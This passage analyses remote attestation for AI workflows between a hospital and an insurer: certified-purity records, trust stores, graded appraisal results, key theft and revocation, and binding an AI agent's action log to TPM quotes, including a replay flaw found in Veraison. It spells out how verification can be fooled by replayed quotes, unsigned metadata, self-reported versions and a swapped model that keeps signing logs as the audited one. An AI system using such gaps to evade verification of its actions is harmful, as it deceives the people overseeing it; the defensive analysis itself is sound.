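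The `log` function appears to be such a function, since it writes to the insurer's log files without creating a directive. McCann's proof that the whitelist is pure takes one category at a time (memory, text and arithmetic, JSON, collections, reading the context, constructing directives), and none of them covers logging. The formal definition of a purity proof also allows only three labels, which do not include "pure logging".

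Read strictly, the theorem does not apply to `call`, because the theorem assumes that every whitelisted function is pure. The practical harm is limited, since a program can add text to the log but cannot choose where the log goes. That makes `log` far less dangerous than a network function. A simple fix would be for the runtime to treat a log message as another directive and let the interpreter write it. Still, the paper's own demonstration program has this problem, and its certificate passed every check.

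McCann acknowledges that reviewers currently check that these functions are pure by reading their code, and that one malicious or faulty function would invalidate the main theorem.

### What the signed fields leave out

The environment signs only information about the program and the software around it, which stays the same from one request to the next. The signature does not cover a nonce, the time of execution, the input or the output. The insurer could therefore sign one record in January and attach it to every answer it gave until December. The signature scheme, Ed25519, always gives the same signature for the same key and message, so the records for two different patients would match byte for byte.

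Neither logic would expose this. Lampson and colleagues say their theory does not include timeliness, and Abadi and colleagues leave out timestamps and replays. Informally, however, Lampson and colleagues give every premise a lifetime and let a conclusion last only as long as its shortest-lived premise. When one process in their system hands authority to another, the certificate typically expires after about 30 minutes. The only date in McCann's record is the timestamp in the certificate's metadata, from which the hospital can learn when the certifier issued the certificate but not when anything ran.

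Mashin's separate run hash does include the input and output, but by the definitions neither signature covers it. Computing it requires no secret, so the insurer could construct a consistent chain for a run that never took place. Once the hospital has stored the value, the insurer can no longer change its account of the run, but the account may have been false from the start. A better record would add the hospital's nonce $n$ and the run hash $r$ to what the environment signs:

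$$\sigma_A' = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{env}},\ H(C) \,\|\, H(\pi) \,\|\, H(\mathit{env}) \,\|\, n \,\|\, r).$$

The insurer could not reuse this record for another patient, but the hospital would still have to assume that the environment reports $r$ accurately.

A smaller omission is that the certifier's signature doesn't cover the certificate's metadata. Changing the certifier's identity there would achieve little, because the signature would still verify only under the real certifier's key. But the timestamp and the whitelist version can be changed without invalidating the signature. For example, the insurer could take an old certificate, raise its whitelist version from 3 to 7 and sign a record containing the altered copy, and both signatures would verify.

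Lampson and colleagues call this situation quoting. "$A$ quoting $B$ says $s$" means only that $A$ says that $B$ says $s$, and they note that $A$ could be mistaken or lying. The hospital's evidence for the whitelist version is a statement of this kind, with the environment quoting the certifier. This matters because, in McCann's scheme, an organisation retires old certificates by raising the minimum version it accepts. A hospital with the program file has a second defence, since it compares the program's imports with the current whitelist whatever the metadata contains. The certifier could also close the gap by signing a hash of the metadata.

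The description of the environment is too coarse for some of the decisions that depend on it. For the runtime, it gives only a name and version. But the two critical Wasmtime flaws that the Bytecode Alliance announced in April 2026 also depended on the compiler, the processor and the security settings. Neither affected users of Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, on the common x86-64 processors. One flaw required Winch, a compiler that users have to select, according to JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1361* (2026), a security notice from the Julia programming language project. The other affected Cranelift on 64-bit Arm processors, but only where the default protections against Spectre, a class of processor attacks, were switched off, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a notice about that flaw.

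A hospital that reads "Wasmtime 43.0.0" in a record therefore can't tell whether the insurer's machine was exposed to either escape. Rejecting that version is the safe choice, but the environment reports its own version number, so an insurer that had not installed the update could write "43.0.1".

All these omissions are inferred from the paper's definitions, and Mashin's software may sign more than those definitions require. McCann's pseudocode for issuing a certificate also leaves the metadata unsigned, as the definition does, but the paper has no pseudocode for creating an attestation record.

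### A small trusted base on somebody else's machine

McCann anticipates the objection that the design still depends on trust, and replies that every secure architecture has a trusted computing base. Operating systems rely on the kernel, and hardware security relies on the processor. McCann judges a base by whether it is small and whether its designers have stated what is in it, and thinks the five components of certified purity meet both tests.

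A small trusted base works well for the insurer, whose own staff can inspect the five components, install updates and see which copy is running. The hospital could read the source code of all five and still not know whether the insurer runs that code, because the components run on the insurer's machine. A small trusted base gives an honest operator fewer places to make a mistake, but it does much less to restrain a dishonest operator.

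McCann plans three kinds of hardening. The first would forbid the whitelisted functions from using any module that can perform input or output, which would presumably force a change to `log`. The second would split the runtime into two operating-system processes, one that runs programs without access to the outside world and one that performs effects. Both would strengthen the guarantee against faulty or malicious code. The third would put hashes of the runtime, the whitelist and the interpreter into the attestation record. The hospital could then state its requirements exactly and detect an insurer that installed the wrong build by accident. But a dishonest insurer could copy the approved hashes into its description, just as it could copy an approved version number, unless something outside its control measured the software.

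### Governance on both sides of a call

Even if every signer is honest, the hospital wants to know whether governance is complete across the whole workflow, which begins on its own computers and continues on the insurer's. McCann calls governance complete when every effect has passed the interpreter's checks. McCann does not prove that completeness at the hospital and at the insurer implies completeness for the combined workflow, and lists the question as future work.

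For a single system, McCann's *The Two Boundaries* reports a formal result that governing a composition amounts to composing the governed parts. A companion paper, *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026), finds that joining programs in sequence, side by side or as alternative branches preserves the limits on what they may do. In such a system, one interpreter receives every directive and checks it before performing the effect.

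McCann attributes the difficulty with calls between organisations to the order in which their two interpreters run their checks. The hospital's interpreter checks that this step may call the insurer, then makes the call. The insurer's interpreter runs its own checks afterwards, and the hospital learns about them from a record returned with the answer. By then the insurer has the patient's file, so if the record is invalid, the hospital can discard the approval but cannot take back the file.

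The hospital could ask for the record first and release the file only if it was satisfied. The definitions permit this, because the record contains nothing about a particular run and the insurer can produce it at any time. The hospital would then know which program the insurer proposed to use, but not whether the insurer actually used it.

Even with better timing, data can end up somewhere the sender's rules forbid. Suppose the hospital's rules allow psychiatric notes to go only to the insurer, while the insurer's rules allow it to share files with a contractor that looks for fraud. The hospital's interpreter approves the transfer to the insurer, and the insurer's interpreter approves the transfer to the contractor. Every effect has passed a check, so governance is complete on each side, but the contractor now has notes that the hospital's rules forbid it to receive. A composition theorem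 useful to the hospital would have to cover whose rules apply to data after it crosses the boundary.

The program in this example could be pure. McCann states that purity guarantees neither confidentiality nor availability, and leaves confidentiality to the interpreter's rules. Abadi similarly notes in his lecture slides, *Calculi for Access Control*, that access-control logics typically give no end-to-end guarantee about where information flows. A pure program can also make a machine unavailable by looping forever or exhausting its memory. WebAssembly runtimes can stop such a program with an instruction budget, a memory cap or a time limit, but the certificate contains no evidence that the insurer has set any of these.

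### Adding up the doubts

A hospital that accepts a record thus relies on several premises, and it can be fairly sure of each while being noticeably less sure of the conclusion. In 1975 Adams and Levine defined the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. They stated the theorem that, in a deductively sound inference, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.

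Suppose the hospital wants to conclude that the insurer's environment ran a pure program, and assigns these chances of failure. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Premise | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The certifier listed and classified the imports correctly | 1% |
| The runtime and the whitelisted functions behave as the proofs assume | 2% |
| Only the rightful owners have used the signing keys | 1% |
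| The environment told the truth about what it checked and ran | 2% |

The sum is 6%, so the conclusion holds with probability at least

$$1 - (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.94.$$

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, all four premises hold with probability $0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.98$, or about 94.1%, which is almost the same as the bound. A hospital that obtains the program file and reads the imports itself can drop the first premise and raise the bound to 95%. The hospital cannot similarly drop the fourth without evidence from outside the insurer's control.

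A long run of valid records also gives the hospital little more evidence for the fourth premise. An insurer that lies about its environment can attach a valid record to every approval, so the thousandth record is no better evidence than the first.

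## Trust stores, acceptance policies and signing keys

The hospital accepts most of these premises before any record arrives, when a staff member adds a public key to its trust store. A verifier using McCann's protocol first looks for the environment's key there, but McCann does not explain how the key should get in. Anyone can generate a key pair and label it as the insurer's, so the hospital needs a reason to believe the label.

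### How keys enter the trust store

The insurer can hand over its key directly. It might print the key's hash in the contract, or an employee might read the hash aloud to someone at the hospital who has called a known number. This is safe but slow. If each of 200 hospitals deals with each of 30 insurers, they need 6,000 such exchanges. Or each organisation can enrol once with a common authority, which signs statements about which key belongs to whom. That takes only 230 enrolments, but the authority can then introduce a false key to everybody. McCann hopes organisations can do without bilateral agreements. They would need such an authority to do so, because handing over a key directly is itself a small bilateral agreement.

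The hospital should also write down what it accepts each key for. Its trust store might look like this:

| Key | Who vouches for it | What the hospital accepts it for | When it leaves the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's environment key | The insurer, in the contract | Records from the coverage workflow | The contract ends, or the insurer reports a theft |
| Auditing firm's certifier key | The firm | Purity certificates | The firm replaces it each quarter, or reports a theft |
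| Whitelist authority's key | Mashin | New versions of the whitelist | Mashin replaces it |
| Appraisal service's key | The service | Results about AMD and Intel machines | The hospital changes service |

The whitelist authority has an entry because McCann wants one body to sign each new version of the whitelist after an independent review. The last row has a restriction because Voit and colleagues suggest that an organisation might trust an appraisal service only for particular types of machine, and might need several services to cover everything it wants to know.

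Some keys require the hospital to trust other parties. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) ask operators to disclose how each piece of hardware evidence reaches the customer. The signatures may lead directly to the chip maker's root certificate or pass through an online service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. An AI server can use both routes, with direct evidence for its processor and a chip maker's service for its GPU. The draft does not rank the routes. A hospital that already trusts its cloud provider loses little by relying on the provider's service, but one that wants protection from the provider should refuse it.

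Software that doesn't check a key's purpose can accept forgeries with valid signatures, as happened at Microsoft in 2023. Intruders whom Microsoft linked to China obtained a key that the company used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, and used it to forge tokens for organisations' mail accounts. Microsoft's mail software should have accepted those tokens only under a different key, but its developers had wrongly assumed that a shared library checked what each key was for. The intruders read mail at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. If the hospital kept all the keys it trusts in one undivided list, it could similarly accept attestation records that a thief had signed in the insurer's name with the auditing firm's key.

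### The compatibility predicate

Once the signatures verify, the hospital applies its acceptance policy. McCann's compatibility predicate gives this policy a standard form. Here $A$ is the organisation that receives a record and $B$ is the organisation that sent it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Compatible}(A,B) \iff\ & B.\mathit{whitelist\_hash} \in A.\mathit{accepted\_whitelists}\\
\land\ & B.\mathit{runtime\_identity} \in A.\mathit{trusted\_runtimes}\\
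\land\ & B.\mathit{certifier} \in A.\mathit{trusted\_certifiers}\\
\land\ & B.\mathit{whitelist\_version} \ge A.\mathit{minimum\_required}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Each organisation fills in its own lists and a program evaluates them. Suppose reviewers find that a function in version 6 of the whitelist secretly sends out crash reports, and Mashin removes it in version 7. The hospital might then adopt this policy:

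```
accepted_whitelists: [9c41..., e07a...]     (versions 7 and 8)
trusted_runtimes:    [Wasmtime 43.0.1]
trusted_certifiers:  [auditing firm's key]
minimum_required:    7
```

The insurer has two servers, and its staff have forgotten to update one of them. The hospital receives a record from each.

| Field | Updated server | Forgotten server | How the hospital learns the value |
|---|---|---|---|
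| Whitelist hash | 9c41... | 52bd... | The insurer reports it |
| Runtime | Wasmtime 43.0.1 | Wasmtime 43.0.1 | The insurer reports it |
| Certifier | Auditing firm | Auditing firm | The hospital checks the signature with the firm's key |
| Whitelist version | 7 | 6 | The insurer reports it |
| Decision | Accept | Reject | |

The policy caught an honest mistake, but a dishonest insurer could have changed the two values in the third column, signed the record again and passed. Of the four inputs, the certifier is the only one the hospital can confirm without relying on the insurer.

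McCann's definitions of the certificate and the record both omit the whitelist hash, although a later passage about managing the whitelist puts it in every certificate. The hash is worth including because it would expose anyone who reused an old version number for a different list.

The predicate also doesn't check which program ran. It would accept a record for `memory`, which reads and writes stored data, as well as one for `call`, so the hospital should add a list of the program hashes it expects. McCann calls the minimum version a freshness requirement, but it tests only the age of the whitelist, so the insurer can still reuse an old record.

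### Keeping reference values current

The hospital needs similar upkeep for hardware evidence. Suppose the insurer installs a security patch on its attested server on Tuesday night, which changes the server's measurement. If the hospital doesn't have the new reference value by Wednesday morning, it will reject a legitimate server. If it never deletes the old value, an intruder can put the unpatched software back and the server will still pass. The hospital therefore needs to accept both values for a short period and then delete the old one.

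Spina and colleagues propose that the verifier collect reference values from the suppliers' signed manifests and component lists, and set minimum firmware versions to prevent rollback to vulnerable ones. The platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the customer who rents the machine sets the values for its own programs. The customer cannot override the vendor's values. If the insurer rents its server, a rogue administrator at the insurer could approve a modified coverage program but not a modified kernel. The hospital would still want the auditing firm, not the insurer, to supply the value for the coverage program.

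Approving a configuration file by its exact hash is awkward when the file changes with every deployment. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues address this problem for a file that controls which programs and commands a cloud host may start inside a protected virtual machine. The file has a fixed template of rules followed by data for one deployment. Their software compares the template's hash with an approved list and reports the data as readable claims, such as the names of the permitted program images. The insurer could then update an image without sending the hospital a new hash for the whole file, and the hospital could still refuse an image it did not recognise.

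Older equipment may have no published reference values. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, slides from the certificate company DigiCert, Trzupek considers an MRI scanner that runs an AI diagnostic model. Regulators cleared the scanner as a fixed configuration, and the hospital cannot take it out of service for a redesign. DigiCert proposes measuring the scanner once, in a known-good state, and using the results as the reference values. This will reveal later changes, but not tampering that happened before the scanner was measured. Trzupek would enforce the checks when the scanner starts and repeat them between procedures, because a shutdown with a patient inside would be dangerous. Trzupek also notes that model weights, unlike firmware, have no standard format for reference values.

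McCann's whitelist is a reference value too, and the paper gives two conflicting accounts of how updating it affects existing certificates. In one, a certificate stays valid when Mashin adds functions to the whitelist, and fails only if its program uses a function that Mashin has removed. In the other, the gate compares the whitelist hash in the certificate with the hash of the list it has loaded. Any addition changes the list's hash, so it would invalidate every existing certificate. Mashin could resolve the conflict by letting the gate accept the hashes of several recent lists.

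### Graded results

An appraisal service that returns only pass or fail has to decide for its customers how serious each defect is. In the IETF draft AR4SI, Voit and colleagues propose grades instead. A service can grade eight aspects of a machine: its identity, configuration, loaded software, files, hardware, data sources, memory secrecy and storage secrecy. Each grade is an integer from −128 to 127 and falls into one of four tiers.

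| Tier | Standard values | Example for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | 2: genuine and supported |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | 32: genuine, but with known vulnerabilities |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | 96: recognised, but not trustworthy |
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | 0: not enough evidence to decide |

The remaining negative numbers are for grades that services define themselves. If several grades apply to one aspect, the service must choose one from the worst tier among them. A customer that does not recognise a number can still act on the tier it belongs to.

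With these grades, the hospital can match its policy to what it is sending. It might require affirming grades for hardware, software and memory before it sends a full patient record, but accept a hardware warning for a general question about coverage rules. The grade for data sources is useful if the insurer's workflow depends on other companies' machines. The server can earn an affirming grade for data sources only if all its essential data came from other attested machines whose own latest results contained no warnings.

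The hospital should also know which grades a machine could deserve. A TPM on its own does not hide a machine's memory from its operator, so the draft by Voit and colleagues would support a customer that rejected an affirming grade for memory secrecy on a machine with only a TPM. Otherwise the customer has to rely on the service's judgement. The draft asks services to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but does not require them to show how they reached a grade. Two services could also grade the same server differently.

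### Evidence with its own verification code

Trustee, an open-source appraisal service, has 11 built-in modules for different types of evidence, and a flaw in any of them can compromise the appraisal of every platform. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built TrustMee to avoid this. In TrustMee, a server sends or names a WebAssembly program along with its evidence, and the appraisal service runs the program in a sandbox to check it.

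A dishonest server could send a program that approves anything. To guard against this, TrustMee has the service hash the program before running it and put the hash in the signed result, together with the public key of whoever signed the program. The hospital's policy specifies which hashes or signers are acceptable for each type of machine. The service must choose the policy without using the program's output, because otherwise a malicious program could report that the evidence came from an Intel machine and cause the service to apply the Intel policy.

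If the hospital's policy lists program hashes, the hospital must update it at every release, but nobody can substitute an older program. If the policy lists a signer such as Intel, the hospital doesn't have to update it for new releases, but an attacker could send an old program that Intel signed before anyone found a flaw in it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore put an expiry date in each signature. A policy that relies on signers has to enforce both expiry and revocation.

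Unlike the hospital's trust store, TrustMee's protects the service from the programs it runs. It links each key to limits on computing time and network access. The service will run a program from an unknown signer, but with little computing time and no network access. The acceptance policy protects the hospital from a false result.

If the insurer moved from AMD to Intel servers, the hospital would need a new policy entry but no new software. But the service has to trust the WebAssembly sandbox. TrustMee uses Wasmtime with the Cranelift compiler on x86-64 processors, and neither of the critical flaws of April 2026 affected this combination. The service must also trust each approved program to interpret its own platform's evidence correctly, because TrustMee cannot detect an unintentional error there. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues measured less than 3 milliseconds of added delay for AMD evidence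 when the host accelerated the cryptography, and no slowdown for Intel evidence once the program was in memory.

### Repeated checks and a publisher that lies

A machine can change as soon as it has signed its evidence, so Spina and colleagues want operators to collect new evidence for as long as a program runs, every 60 seconds by default. In their design, an appraiser inside or beside the protected environment compares the evidence with the reference values. A separate component, the publisher, sends signed verdicts to customers. If the machine stops reporting for twice the interval, the publisher must issue a failure verdict. Customers should also be able to request an immediate check. A credential that depends on a passing verdict should last no longer than two or three intervals.

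The checks are 60 seconds apart, but the hospital's request takes only a few seconds. An intruder could therefore alter the server just after one check, copy several patients' records and restore everything before the next. At that next check, a log of every program the machine has started would still contain the intruder's program, but a hash of the kernel's tables would be back to normal.

A compromised publisher could suppress failures, replay old passes or alter evidence. In Spina and colleagues' design, the protected environment signs the evidence with keys the publisher doesn't hold, and the publisher forwards it. Each message carries a counter that must increase, so the customer can reject a replayed pass. If no message arrives within a set time, the customer treats the machine as untrusted, so the publisher can't hide a failure by staying silent. The appraisal results also go into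 a public transparency log, and any difference between the log and the publisher's messages proves that the publisher lied.

The customer needs to check the forwarded evidence as well as the publisher's signature. The publisher signs each message's status, counter and time with its own key, so a customer that checked only this signature would believe an invented pass. The log helps only if the appraiser submits its results independently, because a publisher that controlled both channels could put the same false result in each. Spina and colleagues also warn that a misconfigured or tampered appraiser could issue false passes with valid signatures. They suggest measuring the appraiser's own policy so that customers can see which rules it applied.

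### A stolen certifier key

Suppose a thief copies the auditing firm's private key. The firm's certificates cover only purity, so the thief also needs a server that will run a hostile program. The insurer's gate skips the import check because of a fault, and its runtime gives other programs access to files. The hospital keeps the records it receives but has not asked for the program files.

| Date | Event |
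|---|---|
| 1 March | The thief copies the firm's key |
| 20 March | The thief signs a certificate for a hostile program and dates it 10 February |
| 22 March | The insurer loads the program and starts sending records that contain the certificate |
| 15 April | The firm discovers the theft |
| 16 April | The firm creates a new key and starts signing with it (rotation) |
| 18 April | The hospital removes the old key from its trust store (revocation) |

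Rotation does not stop the thief at the hospital, because the hospital's trust store contains the old key between 16 and 18 April and the false certificate still verifies. Rotation does help at the insurer, because changing the certifier key clears the gate's memory of accepted programs. The gate therefore rejects the hostile program as soon as the insurer replaces the old key with the new one.

The hospital then has to decide what to do about the records it already has. It can go by the date it received each record, provided that nobody has tampered with its archive. It can't rely on the dates in the certificates, because the certifier's signature does not cover them, and even if it did, the thief could have signed a false date.

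| When the hospital received the record | Status after 18 April |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March | The theft does not affect it |
| 1 March to 18 April | Doubtful, even if the firm really signed the certificate |
| After 18 April, with the old key | Rejected, whatever date it contains |

For the doubtful records, the hospital can obtain the program files and read their imports to tell the hostile program from the legitimate ones. It cannot retrieve any patient data that the hostile program has already written elsewhere. The first row also depends on knowing when the theft happened. If the firm can say only that its key was safe at an audit on 5 January, the doubtful period begins on that date.

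If the thief had taken the insurer's environment key instead, reading the files would not help, because the thief could then sign records of runs that never took place. Hardware makes such a theft harder, but researchers have extracted signing keys even from processors.

The case of the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar shows how discovery and revocation can fail. In July 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false website certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar noticed that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran until the end of August. Investigators could not list all the false certificates because DigiNotar's logs were incomplete, so browser makers removed the company from their trust stores. Browsers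 then also rejected its legitimate certificates, including those on Dutch government websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

### Four ways to withdraw or limit trust

McCann's current way to revoke certificates is to raise the minimum whitelist version. This works well if the fault is in the whitelist. When the hospital raised its minimum to 7, for example, it retired every certificate for the version with the crash-reporting function. But raising the minimum does not limit the damage from a stolen key, because a thief who still has the key can issue a certificate for the new version. McCann is therefore wrong to suggest that a stolen key could not produce certificates that survive a whitelist update. The thief need not even sign again, because McCann's definitions put the version number in the unsigned metadata. Honest programs still need new certificates after the update. If the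 firm reissued the certificate for `call` with the same key, the signature would be identical to the old one, so raising the version cannot separate the firm's certificates from the thief's.

A revocation list is more precise. The auditing firm publishes a signed list of withdrawn certificates or keys, and the hospital checks it before accepting a record. McCann leaves this for future work. Listing individual certificates is enough if the firm has made one mistake. If its signing key is stolen, the firm doesn't know what the thief has signed, so it must revoke the key and issue new certificates to its honest customers. It should sign the revocation notice with a different key, because the thief could forge notices signed with the stolen one. The hospital also needs a rule for when it can't download the list. If it keeps accepting records, an attacker can defeat revocation by blocking the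 download, but if it stops, an ordinary network failure will delay patients' scans.

McCann also proposes a transparency log of certificates. If the hospital accepts only certificates that appear in the log, the thief has to publish the false one on 20 March. The firm can spot a certificate it never issued that same day, 26 days before it discovers the theft in the example. The log also gives genuine certificates a date that the thief cannot change. DigiCert's slides show the basic mechanism working in a deployment, where the company records a server's quote in Rekor, a public log, before it issues a certificate and releases the model's key. But a log does not stop the thief by itself. The firm has to keep comparing the log with its own records, and the hospital has to trust the log's operator or find others who check that everyone sees the same entries.

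With a rule that requires several certifiers, one stolen key is not enough. Suppose each certifier has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, and the thefts are independent. If the hospital requires certificates from two particular firms, the chance that thieves obtain both keys is $0.01^2$, or 0.01%. If it accepts any two of three firms, the chance that thieves obtain at least two keys is

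$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%,$$

and the hospital can keep working if one firm closes or has to replace its key. The independence assumption is generous, because firms may use the same signing software. The rule also gives little protection against mistakes in the whitelist. All three firms would compare the imports with the same list, so all three would certify a program that uses `log`. McCann's certificate has room for one certifier's signature, so the hospital would have to collect separate certificates for the same program.

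The hospital should remove the stolen key at once and use a log to detect such thefts sooner. A second certifier is worth the expense where a false certificate would cause irreversible harm, such as the release of patient records. The whitelist version should be raised only for faults in the whitelist.

### The cryptography underneath

All of this assumes that nobody can forge an Ed25519 signature without the key or find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, so an attacker using the best general method would need about $2^{256}$ attempts to find a program that matches the hash of one the firm has already certified. A hostile author could instead search for any two programs with the same hash, one harmless and one hostile, then submit the harmless one for certification and run the other. This takes only about $2^{128}$ attempts, but that is still far beyond any computer.

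Ed25519 relies on an elliptic-curve problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a machine could compute any Ed25519 private key from its public key and forge signatures. Old records would lose their value as evidence unless something other than the signature, such as an entry in a log, showed that they existed before such forgery was possible. The US standards institute NIST has published quantum-resistant replacements, including the signature scheme ML-DSA. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so it would be larger than McCann's entire 1,347-byte certificate.

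The move to these replacements became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers, testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They had expected to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

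The joint statement doesn't name a scheme, so it gives no grounds for calling Ed25519 or SHA-256 broken. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. That would include Ed25519, but it is one executive's advice, not an official finding. It gives the hospital good reason to plan a replacement for Ed25519, but not to discard its existing records.

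Newer signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. During the transition, the hospital could therefore require both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA signature on every record, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes. If the hospital accepted either signature alone, breaking the weaker scheme would be enough.

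Mashin and the auditing firm could add the second signature through a software update, but hardware quotes are harder to change. Spina and colleagues require ML-DSA or another NIST-approved scheme for the publisher's messages, but note that the chip maker chooses the algorithm that signs a quote and that the operator cannot replace it. They ask operators to disclose which signatures still use older algorithms. The hospital may therefore receive a record that has quantum-resistant signatures but depends on a quote whose signature is not quantum-resistant.

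## Tying an AI agent's action record to the machine that produced it

McCann's record contains nothing about any one patient's approval. The insurer could supply that information in a separate log of its AI agent's actions. Sokolov proposes a signed log entry, called an action evidence package, that records what the agent did, who or what authorised the action, which inputs and tools the agent used, and the outcome. A hash chain links the entries, as it does the steps of a run in Mashin's system.

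The log is weak evidence because the software being checked writes it. If the insurer replaces its audited model with a cheaper one, or switches off a safety filter, the altered system can keep signing well-formed entries that name the audited model. Sokolov compares the log to one written by an aircraft's crew. Investigators also want the flight recorder, which the manufacturer sealed and the crew cannot edit.

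### Putting the outcome in the quote

Sokolov's equivalent of the flight recorder is a TPM quote. Suppose the hospital sends a nonce $n$ with its request:

1. When the insurer's server starts, it measures its software and the model file into the TPM's registers.
2. When the agent has finished, the server hashes the record of what it did, including the outcome. Call this hash $h$.
3. The server asks the TPM for a quote with $h$ and $n$ in the free field. In simplified form, the TPM returns

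$$Q = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{TPM}},\ H(\mathit{registers}) \,\|\, h \,\|\, n).$$

4. The hospital receives the record and the quote. It recomputes $h$ from the record, checks the nonce and the signature, and compares the registers with its reference values.

If somebody changes "denied" to "approved" in the record, its hash no longer matches the one in the quote. The signature also covers the model's measurement and the hospital's nonce, so the insurer cannot reuse one quote for every patient, as it could with McCann's record.

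The TPM signs whatever hash the server gives it, including the hash of an answer that a clerk typed in another building. To rule this out, somebody has to inspect the measured software and confirm that it submits only outcomes its own model produced. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) acknowledges that binding a self-reported outcome to a machine does not turn it into an independently observed fact. The paper is an individual proposal to the IETF, which has not adopted it.

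### Two verdicts

The hospital now needs to know whether the agent was allowed to act and whether the machine was the one the insurer claims. Sokolov gives each question its own set of answers.

| Question | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action allowed? | Authorised | The record shows a valid authorisation under the policy at the time |
| | Unauthorised | The authorisation is missing, invalid or revoked |
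| | Indeterminate | The record is too incomplete or ambiguous to decide |
| Was the machine as claimed? | Attested | The evidence is current and matches the reference values |
| | Contested | The evidence does not match the reference values |
| | Expired | The evidence is stale, or a key or reference value behind it has lapsed |

Any combination of answers to the two questions is possible. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting failure. For example, the insurer's log might show that its medical director authorised the agent to approve spinal scans, while the quote contains the measurement of a different model. A hospital with only the log would find nothing wrong, but the quote gives it positive evidence of a discrepancy, which is more useful than missing evidence.

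These two verdicts do not prove fraud, because an honest approval gets the same ones if the hospital's reference value is out of date. The hospital should hold the approval and ask the insurer what changed.

Conversely, an approved machine can do something nobody permitted. In the IETF proposal, a person allows an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a certain date. If the agent presents a different person's permission, or reuses the number of an earlier payment, the machine still passes its checks but the payment is unauthorised.

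### The experiment

Sokolov tested the binding on one workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated startup filled four registers, the last of which held a digest that stood in for the model. A short program acted as the verifier and checked the signature, the free field and the registers.

| Test case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected state, new nonce | Attested |
| Different digest in the model's register | Contested |
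| Quote from the first case, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome presented with the quote from the first case | Rejected before any verdict |

All four cases came out as Sokolov intended, so the parts work together and a simple verifier can tell these cases apart. Sokolov lists five limits. The TPM was software, so the experiment did not test the security of real hardware. The verifier was a stand-in that did not check a manufacturer's endorsements. The agent's record was synthetic. The mapping from the verdicts to the standard grades for attestation results was provisional. Each verdict was tested in only one way. The test for "expired" used a replayed quote but not a lapsed key, and the test for "contested" used a changed digest but not a changed model. The record was also built to be authorised, so only three of the nine pairs of verdicts occurred.

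### The same idea in a working verifier

Sokolov then replaced the stand-in with Veraison, an open-source appraisal service (Sokolov, 2026, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*). Veraison graded the good evidence "affirming" and graded evidence with a swapped outcome or one altered byte "contraindicated". But it also graded a replayed quote "affirming".

Veraison issues a nonce for each session, but its module for this type of TPM evidence never compared that nonce with the one in the quote. Anyone who had captured one good quote could therefore present it later, whatever the machine was running by then. The signed result still looked as if freshness had been checked, because Veraison copies the session nonce into it. Sokolov found the same omission in the source code of Veraison's other TPM module, while the modules for AMD's SEV-SNP and two Arm platforms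 do make the comparison.

The repair adds a line of code that makes the quote's nonce available to the acceptance policy, and a policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both additions, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one. Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. A contributor's change of 10 July, which a maintainer approved, makes the nonce available but doesn't add the comparison, so a hospital that uses Veraison should make sure its own policy includes that rule.

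For the Veraison test, Sokolov instead put the outcome's hash in a register and gave Veraison the resulting value in advance as the reference value. A hospital cannot do this because it doesn't know the outcome in advance. The IETF proposal describes a better method. The verifier starts from $r$, the approved register value before the action, computes $H(r \,\|\, h)$ from the record it has received, and checks the quote against the result. The latest version of the proposal, from 31 August, reports no test of this method and no results from a hardware TPM.

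### Binding an output and reproducing it

An auditor usually cannot check the insurer's answer by running the same model on the same input, because language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The quote can show which machine state an output was bound to, but not that the model would give the same output again.

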